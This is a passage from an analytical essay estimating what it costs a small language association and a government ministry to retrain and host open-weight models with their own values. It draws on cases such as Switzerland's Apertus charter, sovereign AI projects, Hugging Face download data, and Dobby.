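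Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers, is closer to the association's case. The team wrote nearly 47,000 training examples in the six written varieties of Romansh, mostly dictionary entries and translations. The paper scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human version. The better Apertus model scored 37.3 when translating from Sursilvan, one of the varieties, into German, while Llama 3.3 scored 28.0. From German into Sursilvan, they scored 15.2 and 11.9. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the models probably read Romansh much better than they write it. Apertus has a real lead, but a modest one after so much work.

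### The Swiss AI Charter

The same researchers wrote a constitution for Apertus called the Swiss AI Charter. It has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Under Article 7, the model should "prefer local and decentralized solutions" and apply the principle of subsidiarity.

They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited online and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read the full text of each article and said to what extent chatbots should follow it when dealing with people. The table's last column leaves out respondents who were neutral or unsure.

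| Article | "Always" or "definitely" | Agreement among those with a view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 99.4% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 95.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 97.5% |
| 6. Limits of professional competence | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 94.9% |
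| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5% | 93.6% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 95.8% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the survey is weak evidence for that. Hardly anyone, in Switzerland or elsewhere, opposes clear, accurate and useful answers, and the question didn't ask people to trade one principle for another. Respondents also couldn't choose a different charter or propose a clause.

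In a second, more revealing task, respondents ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning first and ranked collective decision-making, the article that contains most of the charter's recognizably Swiss content, near the bottom. The researchers plan to open the charter to wider participation. The association's general meeting, where members can amend a text before they adopt it, would already allow more participation than this survey did.

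### A Chinese model as judge

To train Apertus on the charter, the team first needed questions on which values matter. They used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to go through a large collection of prompts and label questions as controversial when the answer depends on a person's ideology. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only about half of the items. With some additions from other collections, this produced 72,698 controversial prompts.

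Apertus generated ten answers to each prompt, and five other models, two from Meta and three from Alibaba, generated more. Qwen3-32B received the whole charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9, with an instruction not to think or explain. It also compared the five best answers in pairs. The team then trained Apertus to favor the answers that ranked high.

So a country that had used millions of chip-hours to gain independence relied on a foreign company's model to judge which answers fit its constitution. The team tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer steadily worse, with wrong facts, typos or contradictions, and checking whether the ratings fell. A judge can pass that test and still misread what neutrality means to the Swiss, and the test doesn't show how it would rate an answer about, for example, the status of Taiwan. The test couldn't have detected a slant in Qwen's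 ratings, though there is no evidence of one.

The charter's effect on Apertus is also hard to determine. The published evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, translation, memorization and safety, but they don't compare how well the model followed the charter before and after this training. The closest evidence is a safety test of whether models refuse harmful requests, as Article 4 requires. The larger Apertus failed on 10.3% of direct requests, about the same as other fully open models, which had no Swiss charter. The team also recommends putting an instruction that includes a summary of the charter before every conversation, so a carefully balanced answer about a referendum may come from that instruction rather than from the training.

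Running the association's checklist would settle this with fairly little work. The Swiss team could give the same instruction to the model from before the charter training, ask both versions a few dozen unfamiliar political questions, and have residents compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Until somebody does this, Apertus is good evidence that a country can write its own constitution and train a model on it, but weak evidence that doing so changes the model's values.

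### When to adapt and when to build

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three options for governments. A government can buy access to a company's model, which is quick but sends data outside and leaves the government dependent on the seller. It can combine a purchased model with its own material, for example by letting the model look up answers in a private database. Or it can build its own. Lu and colleagues count adapting an open model as building, along with training one from scratch, because what matters to them is who controls the result.

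They say training from scratch gives the most control, including over the model's values and knowledge, but can be prohibitively expensive. Adapting an open model costs far less and still gives the government full control of the new weights. They describe their framework as neutral. Some of them worked on Apertus or on Singapore's SEA-LION models, so they know the practical problems, but they also have reason to think well of national projects.

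Continued pretraining falls between fine-tuning and training a model from scratch. The group takes a finished base model and resumes pretraining on new material. This can teach the model a language or a body of law in a way that fine-tuning on a few thousand example answers can't. Afterward the group usually has to repeat the post-training.

The Swiss team took this course for its second version. According to the model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued pretraining the original models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger, and added images and audio. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about giving other organizations something to build on.

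The table compares the options, again at $2 per chip-hour. The figures for Apertus 1.5 are rough because they assume it trained at the same speed as the first version.

| Option | Example | Chip-hours | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on 20 million tokens | The association's run, 8 billion parameters | Under 2 | Under $4 |
| Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens | Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 36 | $73 |
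| Continued pretraining on 4 trillion tokens | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 170,000 | $340,000 |
| Continued pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 800,000 | $1.6 million |
| From scratch on 550 billion tokens | Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| From scratch on 15 trillion tokens | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6 million | $12 million |

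Adapting an existing model is the better choice for a government that mainly wants different values. The government can start from a stronger model and spend the savings on people who write and check the answers. Building makes sense when the government must be able to account for every source in the training data, or when it can't risk depending on a foreign company's next release. The ministry could do either, but if it builds, it should expect a weaker assistant for some years and will still need to show that the model learned the intended values.

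### What the association can afford

The association can't build a model from scratch. Even the $40,000 model costs more than the association's whole budget. That model was trained on English text and performs about as well as Llama 2, a 2023 model. The association also couldn't get 550 billion tokens with any amount of money, because the language it needs has only a few hundred pages online.

It can afford a small amount of continued pretraining. Suppose its archive of newsletters, hymn books and school readers holds 3 million words, or 12 million tokens at four tokens a word. The engineer might mix in an equal amount of ordinary text, to protect the model's other abilities, and train on everything four times, for a total of about 100 million tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter base, this would cost less than $30 even at the low efficiency of Goel and colleagues' runs. Repeating a full post-training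 of 4 billion tokens, as Tice and colleagues did, would add about $290.

Preparing the archive would take much longer. At 300 words a page, members would have to scan 10,000 pages and correct the scanned text. At two minutes a page, that would take over 330 hours. Someone would also have to ask the authors or their heirs for permission. The model would probably get the word for "tap" right but still make mistakes in grammar, since even after the Swiss team's far larger effort, Apertus writes Romansh poorly.

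The association could also use Apertus as its base. Before spending anything on training, it could then search the pretraining data for its own language to see whether the model was trained on 300 pages of it or 30,000. The team published the pretrained models separately, so the association could start from one that hasn't been trained on the charter and reuse the public post-training examples, replacing the Swiss articles with its own ten statements. It would lose some general ability compared with a Qwen or Llama base, but it would get the $12 million pretraining stage for free, along with records that companies usually keep private.

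## Hosting the model and keeping it current

Training an adapter costs the association a few dollars, but it then has to pay every month to run the finished model for as long as anyone uses it. Meanwhile, newer models keep outperforming the one it trained.

### One chip for a year

A chip can run a model only while it holds the model's weights in memory. One H100 is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 gigabytes. Renting that chip continuously for a year at $2 an hour costs $17,520.

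Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes in compressed 4-bit form, so hosting the model requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them costs $315,360 a year. This estimate is close to the minimum, because it assumes a steady price and no spare chips and leaves only 40 gigabytes for all the conversations in progress. Rental companies usually offer such chips in servers of eight, so a group might have to rent three servers, for $420,480 a year.

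The association could train an adapter for a model of this size for $640, but hosting the adapted model for a year would cost nearly 500 times as much. Widder and colleagues' objection about computing power is much stronger for hosting than for training.

### Paying for less than a whole chip

Even the small model's chip would be idle most of the time. Suppose 500 members use the assistant on an average day, each member asks six questions, and each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens. That makes 3 million tokens a day, or about 1.1 billion a year.

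An H100 has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory for each new token, which it can do about 200 times a second. One person therefore gets at most 200 tokens a second. But the chip can use a single reading to produce the next token for dozens of people, so its total output can reach thousands of tokens a second. At 2,000 tokens a second, a conservative estimate, it would finish the association's daily work in 25 minutes.

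A hosting company fills the hours the association doesn't use with work for other customers. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, a catalogue of prices, lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 10 cents per million tokens of input. At that rate, the association's 1.1 billion tokens would cost $110 a year. The real bill would be higher because output usually costs more than input, and because the listed price is for a shared, unmodified model, while the association needs a company that will load its adapter alongside the shared base model. If that costs five times as much, the bill would still be only about $550 a year.

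The association could also rent a whole chip for four hours every evening, but the model would then be unavailable at other times, such as when a caretaker needs to write a notice about a burst pipe at seven in the morning. Alternatively, it could put a computer in its office. The table assumes that the computer costs $3,000, has a 24-gigabyte graphics card and lasts three years, and that electricity costs $330 a year.

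| Way of running the 8-billion-parameter model | Cost per year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One rented H100, always on | $17,520 | Idle about 98% of the time |
| One rented H100, four hours a day | $2,920 | Closed mornings and afternoons |
| Computer in the association's office | $1,330 | Somebody has to restart it after a power cut |
| Shared hosting with an adapter | $550 | Members' questions go to a company, which may stop supporting the base |

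Part-time service is much less helpful to a group that wants a very large model. Renting 18 chips for four hours a day costs $52,560 a year, more than twice the association's budget.

### Members' own phones and laptops

The association would pay no rent if members ran the model on their own devices. Compressed to 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on most laptops and the better phones. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second from its memory could produce 15 tokens a second. The minority language takes four tokens a word, so this is nearly four words a second, or roughly reading speed.

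Quality is the bigger problem. Gladstein concedes in the Journal of Democracy that phone-sized models are too weak for activists' agents. Agents are especially demanding because they work in many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. The same model might still be good enough to write a notice about the water.

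Models already do narrow jobs well on phones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. General models for personal devices are improving too. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Meta's open model Muse Glimmer as an example of one that runs on such a device.

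Compression can also change a retrained model's answers, perhaps most in the language it handled worst. The association would have to test the compressed version separately, which takes about 25 hours, and help members install it. If one member in 20 asks for help and each call takes 20 minutes, that comes to 83 hours, or about $4,200 of the engineer's time. In return, members would have more independence than they could with any server, because the board couldn't change or remove a copy on a member's laptop. Somebody who disliked a new spelling rule could keep the old version.

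### Why the work has to be repeated

If the association changes its base model, it has to train a new adapter. The new model's matrices hold different numbers and often have different sizes, so the old adapter's corrections are useless for it.

New bases appear quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists Z.ai's releases of GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A group that chose GLM-5 and spent the spring agreeing on a constitution would have been two versions behind by the end of August.

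Public attention moves on even faster. Hugging Face (2026), drawing on *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi and colleagues, reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The model will still write the same notices in its third year as in its first month. But hosting companies have less reason to keep offering it, and people who have moved on to a newer model are less likely to fix bugs in software for the old one or answer a beginner's questions about it. A part-time engineer depends on that free help more than a ministry's staff do.

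A second version should cost less than the first. The association can reuse its ten statements, its test questions and the teacher's answers that members have corrected. The new base model has to generate new rejected answers and self-written transcripts, about 33 million tokens, which would cost less than $20 at 50 cents per million. Repeating the 60 training runs costs another $528. If the engineer needs 80 hours instead of 200, including a share of the testing, the rebuild costs about $4,500. Members would spend another 45 hours on tests.

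Rebuilding every six weeks would cost more than $39,000 a year and take almost 400 hours of members' time. Once a year is realistic, and the association could reasonably skip a year if the new base model didn't write the language any better.

### How far behind the users will be

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

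Other estimates are somewhat higher:

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

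An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that some open models had learned from the public questions or similar ones, so the smaller estimates may understate the lag.

A retrained model's delay also grows by a day every day, because its score doesn't change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. If a group spent three months retraining it, the model's users would start about 150 days behind and be more than 500 days behind after a year of service.

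These figures are for models that the association can't afford to host. It can afford to host the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which belongs to a family Alibaba released in April 2025 and was far from the best model even then.

How much this matters depends on the task. A notice about the water doesn't need the latest model, and Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. But Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A member with a complicated tax dispute or a teacher planning a whole school year may well turn to ChatGPT, in the majority language. The association would then have authority over the assistant's values only for its members' easier tasks.

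### What suppliers can withhold

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the association can keep using the base it has downloaded. Users of closed models lack this protection. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a closed model, Claude Fable 5. An essay in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, describes this as the first use of such controls on a model instead of chips. The government later reversed the decision.

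The developer can still withhold the next version, as Meta has done with Muse Spark. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing." Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's own threshold for high risk. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards, so this is a serious reason to withhold the model, and it will probably apply to more models as they become more capable. The decision affects many governments, because Llama is the base in 14 of the 36 cases where Chavez and his colleagues could identify what a government-backed model was built on.

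Chavez also noted signs that Alibaba was becoming less open, and said it was uncertain whether its Qwen models would remain open. But both companies still publish some models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, and Hedlin counts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the capable open models. If developers withhold only their most powerful models, the ministry loses more than the association does, because the association could never have hosted those models.

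### China's draft export controls

Governments can also limit what developers release. Limits in China would matter a great deal because most of the capable open models are Chinese. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

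On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until November 15 and required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of publication. It exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so a group can keep using the Qwen or Kimi weights it has.

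In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) reported the commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the rules would treat new models. Open-source releases would get automatic licenses almost as soon as the developer applied. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as a controlled export, but offering it to foreigners through an app or website would not. A group that wants a model with different values can't retrain one through an app, so the rules would restrict the kind of access it needs and allow the kind that doesn't help it.

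CNAS's analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming." *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release by October 22, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing power.

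Chinese releases therefore seem unlikely to end suddenly. But if the draft becomes final, every new release of a listed technology will need a license, and officials could slow approvals at any time.

Another essay in Lawfare compares China's open weights with the subsidized equipment that its companies once supplied to foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits a ministry that builds public services around one family of models better than the association, which could switch to another country's base model for about $4,500. The association can switch only if it has kept copies of its statements, corrected answers and tests outside a supplier's servers.

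### The association's bill and the ministry's

The table adds up the costs of the whole job. The association uses an 8-billion-parameter base model and shared hosting. Its engineer earns $50 an hour and spends 200 hours on the first version, then two hours a week on upkeep. In each later year, the association moves to a new base model.

The ministry runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on 18 chips and employs five specialists at an assumed $100,000 each. It already owns a supercomputer, but those 18 chips can't do other work while they run the assistant, so the table includes their cost at the market price. Training costs are Tinker's prices for 60 runs.

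| Step | Association, first year | Association, each later year | Ministry, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the text | 68 volunteer hours | 20 volunteer hours | Covered by salaries |
| Generating answers | $420 | $20 | $420 |
| Checking answers | 50 volunteer hours | None | $35,000 (700 paid hours) |
| Training runs | $528 | $528 | $38,400 |
| Skilled staff | $10,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
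| Testing by speakers | 59 volunteer hours | 45 volunteer hours | Covered by salaries |
| Hosting | $550 | $550 | $315,360 |
| Upkeep | $5,200 | $5,200 | Covered by salaries |
| **Total** | **$16,700 and 177 hours** | **$10,300 and 65 hours** | **$889,000** |

The ministry spends about 53 times as much as the association. For that, it gets staff on hand to fix its model and a base model that is about three months behind the best closed models when the ministry chooses it. If many citizens used the service, the ministry would need several copies of the model, and the hosting cost would rise accordingly.

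The association can afford its first year only with cheap hosting and unpaid help. Running a whole chip all year would raise the bill to about $33,700. With cheap hosting, paying members $50 an hour for their 177 hours would bring the bill to about $25,500, just over the budget. Training the model on the association's archive would add roughly $320 for computing and more than 330 hours of scanning and correcting.

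The engineer's pay makes up 91% of the association's first-year spending. AI agents could reduce that, but somebody still has to supervise them, answer members' complaints and notice when the hosting company announces it is dropping the base model.

With $8,300 left after the first year, the association would run out of money in the tenth month of the second. If it kept the old model and paid only for hosting and upkeep, the money would last about 17 months. To continue yearly updates, it would have to raise about $2 a year from each of its 5,000 members, unless a public body agreed to host the model and share the engineer.

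## Who has retrained open models so far

The association's plan works in theory, but there are few well-documented cases of small groups doing something similar. Governments have done much more, or at least researchers have documented their efforts better.

### Government projects

The most complete list is the Sovereign AI Index, in which CNAS tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. In January 2026 it covered 139 projects, 50 of them language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* sorts the 50 by how their developers made them:

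| Method | Projects |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 17 |
| Adapted an open-weight base | 19 |
| Both | 4 |
| Not disclosed | 10 |

Of the 40 that disclose a method, 23 used open weights and 21 trained their own model. American companies supplied 23 of the 36 base models that the developers named. Of these, 14 were Llama, 6 were Google's Gemma and 3 were OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper transcribes speech, so adapting it has little to do with a model's opinions.

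By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Only Singapore had used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use it too. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* still finds Llama in 14 projects, so few if any of the new projects seem to use it.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) does not show how many of these governments wanted to change a model's values. It includes projects that serve national security, the economy, or "cultural and linguistic preservation and fidelity", and records each project's purpose, budget, license and technical details, but not the values the model should express. Apertus, with its charter, is one clear case, but counting the others would require searching each project's documents for a written statement of values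 or for training examples on questions that divide the country.

A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, to suit the "Korean linguistic and cultural context". According to CNAS, the consortium used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That comes to 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, or $3.6 to $5.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Like a typical model description, the index entry lists the languages, chips, training stages and license, but not what the model should say when Koreans disagree with one another.

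Retraining a model to add a language can also change its values. A model that writes good Korean has to choose a level of politeness for each listener, which requires some view of age and rank. But developers often translate their post-training examples from English, and a model trained on those may discuss immigration in fluent Korean as cautiously as an American company would. A government that retrained a model this way would have changed who can use it much more than it changed the model's values.

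The benefits to governments are also uneven. Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Most projects build data centers and other infrastructure rather than models. About two-thirds of the world's countries have no project, and 40% of the countries in the index have only one. Still, Nepal, Ghana and Papua New Guinea joined in 2026, and adapting an open model is one of the few kinds of project a poor government can afford.

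Some regional governments have started their own projects. Catalonia launched a language model in 2023. In the first half of 2026, CNAS added six projects from Bavaria, Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Sarawak and Ulsan to its list, as many as in the previous three years combined. Regional governments are closer to their residents than ministries are, but they also have tax revenue and civil servants.

The association could never appear in this index because it has no government backing. CNAS requires at least $250,000 of public money for a model project with a published budget, ten times what the association has. The index is therefore good evidence that states use open weights, but it doesn't show whether small private groups do.

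### What download figures measure

For everyone else, the best evidence is Hugging Face's download records. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Drawing on this work, Hugging Face reported that industry's share fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while the share of independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% to 39%.

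The rise may be smaller than it appears from these figures. When Longpre and colleagues exclude downloads of models more than a year old, unaffiliated users account for 38.7% of downloads over the whole period but only 33.8% for models created in the last year of that period. Chinese companies and online communities gained share in that year.

Downloads also remain highly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues report that 2,875 models, about 0.3% of those they studied, account for 49.6% of downloads. They identified these models by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face gives the same percentage for the 200 most popular models, but the number 200 looks like a mistake.

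The most downloaded individuals published mostly image tools, not models retrained to have new values. Bingsu accounts for 5.3% of all downloads with two models, one that finds faces and hands in pictures so that software can retouch them, and a copy of someone else's object detector. Another user, lllyasviel, accounts for 4.7%, mostly with tools for steering image generators. Together they account for about a quarter of the unaffiliated share.

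Image generators also explain much of the wider shift. Longpre and colleagues date it to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, after which hobbyists began making adapters for particular artistic styles. This is encouraging because it shows that ordinary people will retrain models in large numbers when the tools are easy to use and training is cheap. But the association's results are harder to check, because a fluent speaker has to read every answer, while a hobbyist can see at a glance whether a picture has the right style.

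Many of the popular accounts for language models repackage other people's work. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the account lmstudio-community received 16.4% of downloads, more than any company. It publishes ready-to-run versions of other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for using AI on a personal computer. A compressed Qwen model from this account still reflects the choices Alibaba made in developing it.

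Longpre and colleagues also tried crediting each download to the developer of the original base model. Even then, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. So development has spread to more people, but these figures don't show whether those people changed any model's values.

The figures also leave out the models most relevant to the association. If the association runs its assistant on one server, the engineer may download the model a dozen times while 5,000 people use it. Longpre and colleagues would exclude that model because it has fewer than 200 downloads. Most counts based on popularity would too, since 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face fall below that number, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's summer report. A hundred language associations could each have retrained a model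 without appearing in the download shares.

### Derivatives and compressed copies

Qwen has the most derivatives, which are published models that people have made by changing other models. Counting derivatives might seem a better test, but Qwen's total varies by source. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's figure, Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives Alibaba's own, and 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's fall report, gives the latest.

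| Who counted | When | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | More than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, including every model tagged "Qwen" | March 2026 | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | More than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face | November 2026 | More than 170,000 |

Many of these are compressed copies. According to The AI Wire, the summer report found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Qwen's team had published only 54 of them. If the total of 151,448 includes all the conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it, and GGUF is only one of several such formats. Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other people's models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google.

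*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves out these conversions and models with five or fewer downloads, so its figures are closer to a count of actual retraining. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Most people who retrain an open language model now start from Qwen, and so from the choices its Chinese developer, Alibaba, made in training it. If training on a few thousand examples leaves most of a base model's behavior unchanged, Alibaba has a large influence over models released under other people's names.

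Even this cleaner count doesn't distinguish models by purpose, so a model retrained to solve school algebra counts the same as one retrained to take a different view of marriage. The counts may also become harder to interpret, because AI agents now do some of the publishing. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网科技.

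A researcher could roughly estimate how many Qwen derivatives were intended to change the model's values by reading the descriptions of 1,000 chosen at random. At three minutes each, this would take 50 hours, or about a week of work. If ten of the 1,000 were intended to change the model's values, the true share would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, or about 800 to 2,800 of the 151,448 derivatives. The researcher would miss models with no description, and would still have to test whether the retraining had worked in the others.

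### Attempts by small groups

The best-known example of a language group with its own AI is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days through a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to train models that transcribe Māori, partly to make its archive of older speakers searchable. Mozilla notes that the language has almost no commercial market, and that the license for the recordings keeps them with the communities that gave them.

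Te Hiku Media has authority over its data, which is rare for a group of any size. But a transcription model only writes down what a speaker said, so the project shows little about instilling values. The New Zealand government also granted its language program NZ$13 million over seven years, roughly 300 times the association's budget. That state funding made the small group's success possible, which complicates any simple contrast between states and small groups.

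David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, came closer to changing a model's values in early 2023, when he made RightWingGPT by training a model on several thousand conservative answers to political questions. The computing cost less than $300. On standard political questionnaires, the model then gave mostly right-wing answers, whereas ChatGPT had leaned left. Questionnaires measure stances, so they don't show how the model would have behaved in an ordinary conversation about, say, a family budget. Rozado made it as a demonstration rather than for a community that wanted to use it.

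The experiment is awkward for supporters of open weights because Rozado used a closed model, GPT-3, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers for a fee. But in January 2024 OpenAI retired that generation of models, including the versions its customers had trained. A community that depended on RightWingGPT would have lost its assistant after less than a year.

Some religious assistants use a model without changing its weights. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched for Catholics in 2023, looks up passages in Church documents and bases its answers on them, with citations. This works well for Catholicism because the Church has spent centuries writing down its positions. The association has ten statements and some newsletters, and it mostly wants its assistant to make a habit of offering the language. No document can supply that habit when a caretaker asks for a notice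 about the water.

Firms have also changed models' values. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that no longer avoids subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 such subjects, and its engineers gathered some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. This is one of the clearest cases of an organization using open weights to override another's choices. The retraining mainly removed a habit, though, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so full retraining is far beyond a small group's means.

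### Dobby and its community

Dobby is a harder case because its maker presents it as aligned with a community. Sentient, an AI venture with close ties to the cryptocurrency industry, released the first versions in early 2025. It fine-tuned them from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the size of model the association would use, and later released a larger version based on Llama 3.3. Sentient trained Dobby to favor personal freedom, decentralization and cryptocurrency, and says its responses stay consistent with these views even when users push it to say otherwise. If so, Dobby has something more like a disposition than a stance, at least on those subjects.

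Sentient chose these values, and its own staff did the training with money from investors. The company had raised $85 million in 2024 in a round led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and two cryptocurrency firms. Hundreds of thousands of people then signed up for a digital token that recorded a share in Dobby.

That is impressive uptake for a small group, and many of those people presumably agree with the model about cryptocurrency. But people who join because they like the values have not decided what those values are. A token could also attract people who hoped to sell it later. For the community to have value authority, its members would need a power such as rejecting a draft of the values or replacing the people who write it. The association's general meeting can do both with a tiny fraction of the money.

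Dobby shows that an organization can give a small Llama model an unusual outlook and find a large audience for it. It is weaker evidence that a community can do this for itself, because a well-funded company with its own researchers made Dobby.

These cases somewhat support the view that open release favors those who already have money and staff, but they don't show how many groups tried and failed, or succeeded without publicizing it. Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers suggests why a group might give up. The most common difficulty with open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 18% named fine-tuning or customization. This fits the association's budget, in which running the model costs more than training it. Unlike most developers in such surveys, though, the association's engineer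 works alone, with no colleagues to ask.

### The same groups under closed weights

None of this shows that open release has made small groups worse off, because that depends on what they could have done if every capable model had stayed closed.

| | Every capable model closed | Open weights available |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Write instructions, or fine-tune on the owner's terms | Retrain and run a small model for $16,700 and 177 volunteer hours in the first year |
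| Ministry | The same, or build a model for $12 million or more in computing | Retrain and run a very large model for $889,000 in the first year |

The ministry gains far more financially from open weights than the association does. It avoids more than $11 million in costs and gets a better model. But even without open weights, the ministry could have had a model with its own values if it was willing to pay, while the association could not. Open release therefore changes more about what the association can do.

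Of the 40 government projects that disclose a method, 21 trained a model from scratch and 19 started from an open base model. The governments behind the 21 could probably have had a national model without anyone else's weights, though some would have found it harder. The Swiss team, for example, used a Chinese open model to judge its answers. A group with $25,000 could not have trained any of the 21 models.

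The ministry would also have the advantage if all models were closed. If both it and the association disliked how ChatGPT discussed minority languages, they would have to ask OpenAI to change it. The ministry could offer a contract for every school in the country or threaten a law, while the association could only make a request. Open weights give the association one option that doesn't depend on persuading a company.

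Even if states and firms have received most of the benefit, small groups haven't necessarily lost. Suppose that after a few years, 99,500 people use the ministry's assistant every day and 500 use the association's. The association has 0.5% of the users, but under closed weights it would have had none, and its 500 members get answers they couldn't have gotten before.

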